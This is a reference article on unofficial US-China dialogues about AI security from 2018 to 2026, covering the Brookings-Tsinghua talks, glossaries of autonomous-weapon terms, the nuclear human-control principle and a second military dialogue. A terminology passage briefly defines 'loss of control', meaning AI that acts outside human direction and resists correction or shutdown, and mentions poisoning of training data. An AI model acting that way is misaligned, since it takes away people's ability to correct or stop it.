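# Unofficial US-China dialogues on AI risk, 2018 to 2026

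## What unofficial dialogues are and who takes part

Unofficial US-China dialogues on artificial intelligence (AI) are private meetings where scholars, former officials, retired officers, scientists and company researchers from the two countries discuss its security risks. The participants cannot commit their governments to anything. Think tanks and universities have run these meetings since about 2018, on subjects ranging from weapons that pick their own targets to AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop.

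The two governments have talked about AI far less. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to open an official dialogue, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The governments then held no formal discussion of AI risk for two years, until Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to resume talks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026) by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Unofficial meetings continued during those two years. Some participants say these meetings prepared the ground for official steps, but the evidence for this is largely their own testimony.

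### Three tracks

Diplomats classify these contacts by who takes part. Track I means official talks between governments, in which each delegation speaks for its state. One example is the Geneva meeting, which the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) as the first meeting of the intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

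Track II means unofficial talks between people who hold no government post at the time. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, describes them as "non-governmental, informal, and unofficial contacts" between private citizens or groups. Participants may know serving officials well, but the other participants understand them to speak for themselves. The longest-running example on AI and security with a public start date is the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, convened by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, said at a public Brookings event (2025) that it has run since October 2019.

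Track 1.5 lies between the two. The talks are unofficial, but some serving officials take part, usually in a private capacity. On 25 August 2026 the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, held the third round of one such dialogue in Beijing. About 40 people attended, and the subjects included AI, trade, healthcare and food security. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) and Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) both list personnel from Chinese government departments among the participants. The Americans in both lists come from "strategic" and business circles, such as John L. Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's trustees. Neither list identifies a serving American official, so the only officials taking part may have been Chinese.

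### How an idea can reach a government

In an unofficial dialogue, a professor can float a proposal without committing anyone. The same proposal from an official would be close to an offer, and a refusal or a leak would have consequences. R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, said in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that experts can explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability in the outcomes". In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, an NPR report of September 2026, Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, said that people talk more candidly when they feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public.

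Participants then test ideas on each other. According to a commentary in China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, past expert exchanges on AI and military security clarified terminology, reviewed case studies and simulated incidents. The commentator valued the simulations most. Handbooks on Track II recommend a similar approach. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for people who organise such meetings, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) cite the practitioner Peter Jones's advice that participants should analyse the dispute together and then develop options, instead of repeating their positions. They add that Jones wrote mainly about violent conflicts, often between groups inside one country, so his advice fits AI only loosely.

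Ideas that withstand discussion can reach officials in several ways. Participants can, for example, brief former colleagues. Edelman, drawing on his own time in government, said that serving officials don't have time for long dialogues and detailed studies, and rely on outside experts for both.

Participants can also publish joint recommendations. In October 2025 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of their Track II dialogue on the digital economy. The delegates agreed on recommendations to both governments, published as the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2026). The delegates wanted existing Track II dialogues to be a basis for Track 1.5 and later Track I talks. On wireless technology, they hoped to give official negotiators a "technical menu".

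Participants can also take office. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is a think tank under China's industry ministry, and some of its past leaders have become government officials, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Kahl and Edelman moved from government into the dialogues, and a later administration could appoint either of them again.

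Officials sometimes start the exchange themselves. China suspended military talks with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, who was then the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, later told KPBS that her side floated ideas in Track II meetings about the level and topics of renewed talks, "then we took it back into the formal channels" and negotiated there. Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to restart the talks. Beran's account is first-hand, but it concerns military communication, not AI. She also has a stake in Track II dialogues as the incoming president of the National Committee, which runs several of them.

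Governments can ignore what these dialogues produce. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in an economic dialogue run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the same reporter that unofficial talks can gain time and prepare new engagements, but need some government support on both sides to work. Some participants found the Trump administration less engaged with them than its predecessors, which makes briefing US officials less effective even when the ideas are good.

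### Who sits on each side

The Americans are mostly former officials and independent scholars. Kahl now works at Stanford and Brookings. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, has joined Track II talks on military AI. Ryan Hass worked on China policy in government. He directs Brookings' China centre and has spent seven years in the Brookings dialogue with Tsinghua.

Their Chinese counterparts tend to work in universities, research academies, industry associations and large companies. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, invited three people with long experience of Track II to the centre's podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026): a professor at Tongji University, another at Fudan University, and a director at Alibaba's research institute. The Chinese delegation to the 2025 digital economy dialogue included a dean from Peking University, a researcher from the Chinese Academy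 of Sciences and the executive secretary of the national semiconductor industry association.

None of these people needs to hold a government post, but their employers have closer ties to the state than Brookings or Stanford does. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government connections on average. The Chinese government probably exerts more political influence over universities and companies than the American government does, and it is more directly involved in developing advanced AI. They give the example of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which develops large models and receives funding from the central and municipal governments.

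The same guide warns that government ties may limit what Chinese participants can say and may change how foreigners interpret it. A remark from a Tsinghua scholar could be a good indication of official thinking, a position cleared in advance, or the scholar's own opinion, and an American participant will often be unable to tell which. In *China-US launch AI dialogue*, Concordia AI introduces the views of scholars at Tsinghua, Fudan and a leading foreign policy institute, and cautions that these views are not official policy, though they help to shape the domestic debate. Concordia AI has put forward its own proposals for international cooperation with China on AI governance, so it is not a neutral observer.

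Little is public about how participants on either side report back to their governments. Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, told Global Times that the Track 1.5 dialogue lets participants convey assessments and "feasible proposals to decision-making departments", but he did not name the departments. Beran described taking ideas from Track II into official channels, but as an official already responsible for the issue. Neither described a written report or a regular debriefing.

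Few technical people from either side have taken part. Concordia AI surveyed the dialogues in May 2024 and found that participants were mainly foreign policy and military experts, with fewer academic scientists, company representatives, or specialists in biosecurity and cybersecurity. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023, are an exception.

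### Terms the participants use

The military talks deal first with autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. The two governments define the term differently, so wording that both accept may cover different weapons under each definition.

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems a state uses to order, release or withhold its nuclear weapons. States could use AI at many points before the launch decision, for instance in software that interprets early-warning data. Sun Chenghao of CISS considers a total ban on AI in these systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines instead.

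A confidence-building measure is a step short of a treaty, such as notification or a shared definition, that lowers the risk of one side misreading the other. Xiao Qian worries that one country could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. She proposes parallel scenario exercises, work on common terminology and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Such a channel helps only if the other side answers. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026 that during the 2023 spy balloon incident the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

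Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. The concern grows as systems become more capable, so it often comes up alongside artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that equals or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. In 2025, the digital economy delegates linked it to agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

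Translation complicates these dialogues because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. English usage is inconsistent too. In English, Concordia AI uses "AI safety" for protection against accidents and misuse, and "AI security" for protection of the AI system itself against attack. But the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and its partner write that American discussion of "AI security" centres on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, cyber operations and loss of control, most of which Concordia AI would class as safety. Two delegations can therefore agree to discuss *anquan* with different agendas in mind.

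### The Cold War precedent

Scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain began to meet at the Pugwash Conferences in 1957 to discuss nuclear arms control, and the Dartmouth Conferences brought American and Soviet public figures together from 1960. Kraft and Sachse, whose 2020 history Guest and colleagues draw on, write that scientists at Pugwash never managed to set aside their national loyalties. Still, the belief that they could helped to maintain goodwill when relations between the blocs were bad. Soviet participants were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs, much as Chinese participants are now. Pugwash also lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics thought biased towards communism, and the Johnson administration kept its distance for fear of political attack. Edelman points out that the comparison with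 AI is limited because private companies and universities developed AI and no state has a monopoly on it. An understanding between people close to the two governments would therefore leave out many of those who build the systems.

### The channels, and how much of them is visible

Most of what happens in these meetings is kept private. Guest and colleagues recommend a "Chatham House" norm, under which participants may use what they learn but may not reveal who said it, and suggest that organisers consider keeping some or all names from the public. They concede that secrecy reduces accountability. The National Committee's digital economy dialogue is off the record apart from its agreed text. IDAIS is more open about its conclusions. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, cites statements from IDAIS's Ditchley and Beijing meetings as Track II consensus texts in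 *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

The public record is incomplete, and most of it comes from participants, who have reason to believe the dialogues are worthwhile. Kimmel found a sign of this when he asked two groups of experts to rate how feasible progress would be on twelve possible subjects for official AI talks. Experts involved in Track II work on AI safety gave higher ratings on nearly every subject than veterans of official US-China negotiations did.

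The number of unofficial US-China dialogues on AI is uncertain. Concordia AI has published a count, but it covers dialogues between China and any Western country, not only the United States. That count, from May 2024, lists eight Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues focused on AI that had taken place since 2022. Two of them dealt mainly with the safety of the most advanced AI. At least 40 US-China dialogues on all subjects were running at the time. Kimmel cites a later Concordia AI count of 12 Track II dialogues, also between China and the West, but does not give its date or the rule for inclusion. The increase from eight to 12 suggests growth but does not measure it, because the later count may follow a different rule.

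The table sets out four channels whose organisers are public.

| Channel | American or Western organisers | Chinese organisers | First meeting | Subject | Public product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue (Track II) | Brookings Institution | CISS, Tsinghua University | October 2019 | AI and national security | Public events and podcasts with participants |
| IDAIS (Track II) | Scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell | Scientists including Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin | October 2023 | Extreme risks from advanced AI | Joint statements |
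| Digital economy dialogue (Track II) | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations | China-U.S. Green Fund | Date not given in the 2025 text; eighth round in October 2025 | Semiconductors, AI, 5G and 6G | Consensus agreement with recommendations |
| China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue | Asia Society | International Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee | 2023 | The whole relationship, with AI as one subject | Summaries in Chinese official media |

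## The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue on military AI, 2019 to 2024

In July 2019 Tsinghua CISS held a session on AI at the World Peace Forum, an annual security conference in Beijing. Afterwards, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, the chair of CISS and a former Chinese vice foreign minister, whether the two institutions could start a US-China dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian gave this account in January 2025 at a public Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). The two teams first met in October 2019.

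Other speakers at the webinar put the origin earlier. Chris Meserole, who helped to set up the dialogue at Brookings, dated the idea to about 2018. An AI system had beaten the best human players at the board game Go, people in both capitals were talking about an arms race, and the two countries had almost no way to discuss it. Meserole feared that each country would arm in response to the other without understanding its intentions. He also believed that norms against nuclear proliferation had begun between two powers and then spread, so he wanted to start with bilateral talks rather than a global forum. Andrew Forrest, the founder of the Minderoo Foundation, traced the project to a conversation with "a very senior leader", whom he did not name. These accounts can all be true, but each gives some of the credit to the person telling it.

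Forrest's foundation and the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, paid for the dialogue. The dialogue's first findings appeared in Noema, a magazine the institute publishes.

The second round took place in Munich in February 2020. The pandemic then forced the teams online, and they held the third round by video that October. When travel resumed, they met in third countries. They had completed nine rounds by February 2024 and 11 by January 2025. Xiao and Zhu (2024) write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the teams kept to two rounds a year even when relations were at their worst. They also concede that the discussions "progressed haltingly" as trust declined, and Xiao said at the webinar that new sanctions made the meetings harder.

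Xiao and Zhu, who both work with CISS, add that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. This is a more regular link to government than most participants in unofficial talks describe. It also makes the Track II label questionable, because a meeting that officials attend is close to Track 1.5 even if they only listen. Xiao and Zhu do not name the observers or the departments.

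The Chinese team had military expertise. Tsinghua CISS's interim report, *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), lists 17 members, including two retired senior colonels who had worked at China's National Defense University, and says that a few important members preferred to stay anonymous. Two professors from the National University of Defense Technology, which the Chinese military runs, later joined the group that wrote the Chinese glossary. Colin Kahl led the American delegation from about 2023.

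### The essay by Fu Ying and John Allen

The teams kept the first three rounds confidential. In December 2020, 14 months after the first meeting, Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired US Marine general who was then president of Brookings, published their conclusions in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020). They wrote separate essays under that title, so readers can compare what each took from the same meetings.

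According to Allen, the teams had discussed whether some targets or regions should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, and how human oversight and proportionate force could prevent unintended escalation. They had also discussed limits on the data that militaries use to train such weapons, including a possible agreement against "poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts a system's training data so that the system mistakes, say, a civilian vehicle for a military one. The fourth subject was what the two countries could do to build international norms.

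According to Allen, both teams affirmed three points:

- The use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly the principles of distinction and proportionality.
- These weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", particularly because the technology has limits.
- The two sides should keep talking about the risks.

Distinction requires an attacker to tell military targets from civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack that would harm civilians excessively compared with the expected military advantage. Both rules long predate AI, so the first point mostly confirms that existing law applies to a new technology. Allen went a little further, writing that developers as well as operators would need training and would have to bear responsibility for compliance.

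Fu covered much of the same ground but used "proportionality" more broadly. She wrote that a state defending itself must match its force to the seriousness of the attack, which is a rule about going to war. Allen paired the word with distinction, which points to the rule about conduct within a war. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes Thematic Session on AI and International Security* (2020) reports that Li Bin, who led the Chinese team, referred to both bodies of law at a session the day after the essay appeared. The two sides could agree on "proportionality" without settling which decisions it should constrain.

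Fu's essay contains more proposals. She considered a total ban on AI weapons unrealistic, because states would take too long to agree on one and militarisation was "all but inevitable". Instead, she wanted states to prohibit decision-support systems that take no account of responsibility or risk, restrict the damage an AI-enabled strike can cause, and set a threshold for human involvement. She also wanted them to regulate how militaries collect and label training data, since bad data could lead a commander to a wrong decision. Fu wrote that both sides had agreed on the need for restraint, but she did not make clear how many of these measures the Americans supported.

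One explicitly Chinese proposal, from Fu's team, was to grade weapons by autonomy on a five-step scale: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. Governments could then attach stricter rules to higher grades. The scale resembles the one engineers use for self-driving cars and has a similar difficulty, because a weapon can have several modes and move between grades during a mission. In April 2024, Xiao and Zhu still listed classifying weapons by autonomy as a subject for future research.

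At the next day's session, Chinese experts also proposed a "traffic light" rule that would bar AI-enabled weapons from attacking civilian targets and confine them to fully identified military ones. Fu suggested a select committee on AI governance, modelled on the Pugwash Conferences, that would bring together researchers, officials and policy specialists. Neither institution mentioned such a committee when it summarised the dialogue in 2024.

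Allen mainly argued that governments should negotiate before deployment, because militaries will be less willing to give anything up once they have bought AI systems and built their plans around them. Both authors therefore called for official talks. An agreement about AI and the decision to use nuclear weapons became the dialogue's best-known result, but neither author reported one.

### Memos, scenarios and mixed teams

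Before the early rounds, the two sides exchanged memos on agreed topics. Meserole thought the most valuable were those on failure modes, the ways AI systems go wrong. He argued that if officials believe their rival does not understand how AI fails, they will expect it to skip time-consuming tests and field its weapons sooner. They then have a reason to shorten their own tests to keep up. The rival can reason in the same way, and both may end up with unreliable weapons that neither would have fielded alone.

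The memos addressed the belief that starts this process. An American who has read a careful Chinese account of AI failures can no longer argue that the Chinese do not understand the problem, and the same is true of a Chinese reader of an American account. Some evidence from outside the dialogue supports Meserole on this point. *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) found that Chinese military scientists were beginning to debate safety, legal and ethical questions about AI weapons.

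However, a military can know that a system is unreliable and still field it without taking the time to prevent failures, because it fears defeat more than accidents. The memos also came from scholars and retired officers, who do not decide when a weapon is ready. Meserole said the exchange helped participants rebut people who wanted to rush military AI into service, but he gave no example of a military that tested a weapon for longer as a result.

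He also credited the teams' agreement at the start to keep their work private, and the dinners and side conversations that built personal relationships. The two in-person rounds before the pandemic gave the participants some trust to rely on when they had to meet by video.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote many of the scenarios. She began with simple hypotheticals to get participants away from their prepared remarks. Her scenarios did not reveal which country was which, so nobody had to defend their own government's conduct. In a typical case, an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident that could have happened to either side, and the participants had to work out how to stop it from escalating.

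Later the teams played full games. When they met in person, Schneider put Americans and Chinese on the same team and gave them a scenario in which an AI mistake threatened to escalate a conventional war. The games' subjects ranged from accidents with conventional weapons to disinformation and the use of AI alongside nuclear weapons. Schneider had wondered whether the group was ready to discuss nuclear use, and found that it was. Xiao and Zhu mention further scenarios involving autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large AI models that advise commanders in battle. They explain that the teams needed hypothetical cases because there were few real ones.

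The two sides took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider found their choices revealing because they showed what each side feared and where those fears differed. She did not tell the audience what the differences were. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, said the games had taught him that AI can give commanders better information faster while also creating uncertainty that leads to escalation. He recalled that almost everyone in the room wanted to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve what the system does.

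Leaving the countries unnamed makes discussion easier because it removes some of the difficulties of a real crisis. After a real collision in the Taiwan Strait, each government would know whose weapon had fired, would have to answer to allies and a public, and might suspect that the apparent accident was deliberate. The games therefore show that experts from both countries fear accidental war, but reveal much less about how the two governments would behave. Schneider called her account "pretty optimistic" and said that the games had also exposed disagreements and misperceptions.

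### What the two sides had agreed by April 2024

Brookings and CISS published separate summaries on 5 and 6 April 2024, a few weeks before the first official US-China talks on AI. Both institutions had reason to show that their work was useful. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the American side's summary published by Brookings, reported agreement on three substantive points and on the need for a glossary.

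| Subject | Reported in December 2020 | Reported by Brookings in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| International law | AI-enabled weapons should comply, particularly with distinction and proportionality | The same |
| Human role in weapons | "Appropriate human oversight or control", particularly given technical limits | "Appropriate human oversight or control" |
| Nuclear weapons | No agreed point | Humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use them |
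| Terminology | No agreed point | The teams need a glossary of AI terms |

The wording on conventional weapons had hardly changed in more than three years. The 2024 text still did not define "appropriate" or set the threshold of human involvement that Fu had asked for in 2020. A military could accept this wording whether it requires an officer to approve every shot or only to switch the system on. Forrest claimed at the webinar that the project had achieved "a proper consensus on humanity's role in future conflicts", but the published points don't support so broad a claim.

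The point about nuclear weapons was new and more precise. In Brookings' words, humans "must maintain control over and be responsible for the final decision". This rules out a system that launches nuclear weapons by itself. It does not restrict AI at earlier stages, such as interpreting a radar warning or recommending a response, where a mistake could mislead the person who decides. Biden and Xi affirmed human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons in November 2024.

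CISS's interim report described the work on terminology and scenarios, and reported agreement that the world should watch for unpredictable AI systems, biased algorithms, and misuse by hackers or terrorists. It did not mention the nuclear principle or list distinction and proportionality. The omission does not show that the Chinese team rejected the nuclear principle. The team may have wanted to leave a sensitive subject to its government, or may have written a more general summary. Of the two institutions, only Brookings reported the principle in April 2024. Kahl also raised it at the joint webinar nine months later, after the presidents had endorsed it.

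Several questions from 2020 are missing from both lists. The teams reported no agreed list of off-limits targets, no "AI-free zones" and no rule on training data. Xiao and Zhu say the teams did exploratory work on confidence-building measures, but describe none that both sides accepted. They blame declining trust, military confrontation and competition over technology.

Brookings suggested that the official talks cover how human oversight could prevent unintended escalation, and how to handle dangers to both countries, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids or the release of dangerous pathogens. It also suggested discussing how each side could establish who had made a deepfake video and why, and which channel it should use if a fake from one country began to spread in the other. CISS planned more work on military scenarios, including rules for the use of AI weapons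 and procedures for controlling a crisis. Xiao and Zhu expected the governments to prefer civilian AI governance to military AI, which they thought too sensitive.

The two sides may understand even the agreed terms differently. In *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI*, Sun and Liu (2024) contrast China's "people-centered approach" with an American approach that, in their view, requires only human involvement in decisions. Sun and Liu both work at CISS, and American officials would probably object to the word "only". The glossary was an attempt to make such differences explicit.

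### Two glossaries instead of one

In 2022 the five nuclear powers that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, including the United States and China, published a joint glossary of nuclear terms after what Xiao described as ten years of difficult discussions. She said this had encouraged the two teams of scholars, who were attempting a similar glossary for AI.

CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings proposed 42. Published accounts of what happened next are inconsistent. CISS said that 25 terms had reached "joint interpretation" by February 2023, while Xiao and Zhu wrote of "consensus on 25 terms". But Brookings said that the teams set out and compared definitions that government agencies in each country had already published, without trying to find shared ones. The finished glossaries fit Brookings' description better, because the two sides define many of the same terms differently.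 The "consensus" may have been about which terms to include, or about what each side meant by them.

At the ninth round, in Munich on 18 February 2024, the teams discussed the first six terms: weapons systems, unmanned systems, autonomous weapons systems, lethality, autonomy versus automation, and human-machine interaction. In August, each team published its own document covering these and other terms. The Americans wrote Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), and the Chinese wrote Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), which has 26 entries. Readers have to compare the two themselves. Both teams drew on government publications where they could, and the Americans stated that none of their definitions was official.

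A parallel glossary can show where two sides disagree, even if it cannot settle the disagreement. Dong Ting of CISS, who joined the working group in September 2023, gave "meaningful human control" as an example. The American entry, taken from a primer by the researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, has three conditions: operators make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge that their action is lawful; and the weapon's designers and testers, and those who train its operators, have made effective control possible.

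The Chinese entry begins with a warning that this is a scholars' concept, not an official military term. It then requires a human to confirm the weapon's action at critical points, such as during target verification and just before the strike. As written, this is stricter than the American conditions, which could allow an informed operator to activate a well-tested defensive system and let it fire several times. The Chinese wording seems to require human confirmation before each strike.

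According to Xiao and Zhu, the teams also failed to agree on how to separate autonomy from intelligence. The reason is that their glossaries defined "intelligent weapons" differently. The Americans borrowed a technical standard that measures a machine's intelligence by how far it can act autonomously in a given setting. The Chinese defined the weapons by their equipment, including AI and sensors, which gives them some ability to decide, track and attack. The Chinese definition allows for a weapon with a great deal of AI and little autonomy, which is harder to describe using the American one. Negotiators of an arms control agreement would have to choose whether to limit autonomy or intelligence.

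### "Autonomous weapon system" under two definitions

The American glossary's entry for "autonomous weapon system" quotes directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal policy on such weapons. The current version of the directive, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines the term as a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying a particular target or group of targets to attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the Pentagon kept its 2012 definition but removed the word "human" before "operator". The change matters little in practice because the directive defines an operator as a person.

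The definition depends on what the weapon can do by itself. A weapon that an operator watches and can stop is still autonomous, and the directive calls it "operator-supervised". An autonomous weapon does not have to be lethal. If a person chooses the target and the weapon only tracks it or guides itself there, the weapon is semi-autonomous. The person must choose specific targets, such as "that formation of tanks", rather than a type of target, such as "any tank of this model".

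The directive permits autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to approve many of them before development and again before use. It exempts some defensive systems from this requirement and does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles or cyber tools.

The Chinese glossary quotes a diplomatic document, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). China submitted it to the UN talks in Geneva on whether to restrict such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The paper leaves the general definition open and divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. China proposed to prohibit a weapon that has all five of these characteristics:

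- It carries a lethal payload.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what people expect.

An "acceptable" weapon may be highly autonomous, but it always stays under human control and complies with the laws of war, and people can suspend it at any time. Each country would decide for itself how to regulate these weapons.

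The Aegis combat system on US Navy ships shows the difference. Aegis can defend a ship against incoming missiles and has modes with different levels of autonomy. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre 2023), a commentary on the directive by the official who led the drafting of the 2012 version, calls it a supervised autonomous weapon. The US definition therefore covers Aegis, although the Navy may not need senior approval to use it for a ship's own defence. The Chinese proposal clearly would not ban Aegis, because its crew can stop it and it does not fire regardless of the target. The proposal would treat it as acceptable if its crew uses it lawfully. Nor would the proposal ban the US Army's Patriot air defence system, which Scharre also mentions as having several levels of autonomy.

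Scharre does not apply the Chinese paper to weapons. The other classifications in the table follow from the wording of the two documents.

| Weapon | Pentagon directive | Chinese working paper |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis in an autonomous mode | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Outside the ban; "acceptable" if the crew can suspend it and uses it lawfully |
| Homing missile fired at a target that an operator chose | Semi-autonomous | Outside the ban, because a human took part in the task |
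| Simple pressure mine | Outside the directive, which excludes mines | Outside the ban, because it does not learn |
| Armed drone that finds its own targets and cannot be recalled, but attacks only radars and does not learn | Autonomous | Outside the ban, but not "acceptable" because nobody can suspend it |
| Unarmed surveillance drone | Outside the directive | No humanitarian concern, because its autonomy plays no part in killing |

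The armed drone shows a gap in the Chinese paper. A weapon that lacks one of the five characteristics escapes the ban, but it still fails the test for acceptable weapons if nobody can stop it. The paper does not explain how states should treat such a weapon. A mine comes even closer to being banned. It is lethal, acts without a human, kills whoever steps on it and may have no off switch, so it can have every characteristic except the ability to learn.

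A weapon with all five characteristics would be of little use to any army, since its own side could neither stop it nor rely on it to spare friendly troops. States would therefore give up little by accepting the proposed ban. Seven European countries proposed a broader ban at the same talks. According to the *CCW Report* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the negotiations, they wanted to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Such a weapon would be banned even if it did not learn or kill indiscriminately.

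The difference would matter if the two governments promised to notify each other before testing an autonomous weapon. Under its own definition, the Pentagon might have to report a test of Aegis in an autonomous mode. China could report nothing about a similar Chinese system if it read the promise as covering only "unacceptable" weapons. Each side could then accuse the other of bad faith, although both had followed their own definitions.

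The two documents also have different purposes. The directive sets rules for how the Pentagon develops and approves its weapons, while the working paper sets out for other governments what China would support in a treaty. Comparing them therefore reveals little about the rules that Chinese commanders follow. At the webinar, Schneider said that the United States had published its military AI policies and that the group was still waiting for comparable statements from China.

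The American entry may also become outdated. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, reports continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means as the Pentagon puts more AI into its weapons. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine that describes future systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, but the doctrine describes this as current practice that future systems will depart from.

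## A second military dialogue: weapons testing and accident investigation, 2018 to 2024

In mid-May 2024, while the two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva, another group of American and Chinese experts met in Thailand to discuss military AI. Its best-known American member is Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He joined around 2020, just after leaving the military. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams were then working on principles and later wrote glossaries, while the group that met in Thailand went on to write guidance for weapons testers.

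Most of what is public about the dialogue's meetings comes from one article, DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. The reporter, Brandi Vincent, interviewed Shanahan and an anonymous former senior US official. Both spoke before they left for Thailand and asked her to publish only after the meeting, so the article covers their plans for the session, not its results. They also had an interest in defending talks they had spent years on. The article quotes no Chinese participant.

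### Who organised the series

DefenseScoop does not name the organiser, but it was very probably INHR, an organisation registered in the United States with a branch in Geneva. INHR and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, run a dialogue on AI and the military. They call it "trilateral" because an international delegation joins the American and Chinese ones.

According to INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), this dialogue convened a working group on AI and biology in Thailand and the United States in May 2024. The anonymous official had told DefenseScoop that the group planned to take up that subject next. The dates also fit, since the official said an expert first suggested AI as a topic around 2018, and INHR's *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025), the notice for a UN event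 in Geneva, dates its dialogue to 2018. Shanahan is also connected to the co-host, as CNAS's *An Inside Look at Track 2 AI Meetings* (2026) lists him among its consultants and fellows. INHR mentions "retired generals" among the participants but doesn't name them, so it remains an inference that its dialogue is the one the official described.

The Chinese partner was probably the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). In *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, lists €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risks organised by INHR and CACDA. It also lists $100,000 for the Brookings dialogue, so the two military series shared a funder.

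INHR's dialogue has drawn people from 13 countries, including Russia, India and several in Europe. Participants include Zhang Ling, a retired associate professor at China's National Defense University, and Vadim Kozyulin, who works at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy. The wider membership may make it harder for Americans and Chinese to speak frankly about each other, but it also brings in people who could judge a dispute between them.

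### Definitions and a voluntary code of conduct

When Shanahan joined, the participants were writing shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for the use of autonomous weapons. He said that the two sides had been "talking past each other" because the Chinese defined lethal autonomous weapons differently, and that he understood the difference only once both sides had written their definitions down. Translating ordinary words also caused trouble. For example, where the Americans said "system", the Chinese used a word that was translated back into English as "platform". An American might count the software that picks a target as part of the system, while a "platform" could mean only the vehicle that carries the weapon.

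The code is probably the draft that the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation based in Geneva, released as its *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*. The Centre spent two years consulting academics and former officials from China, the United States, Europe and Latin America, including people who had worked in intelligence and weapons design. Some had attended the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The Centre wanted them to set aside their countries' public positions and look for limits before AI-enabled weapons became too common to restrict.

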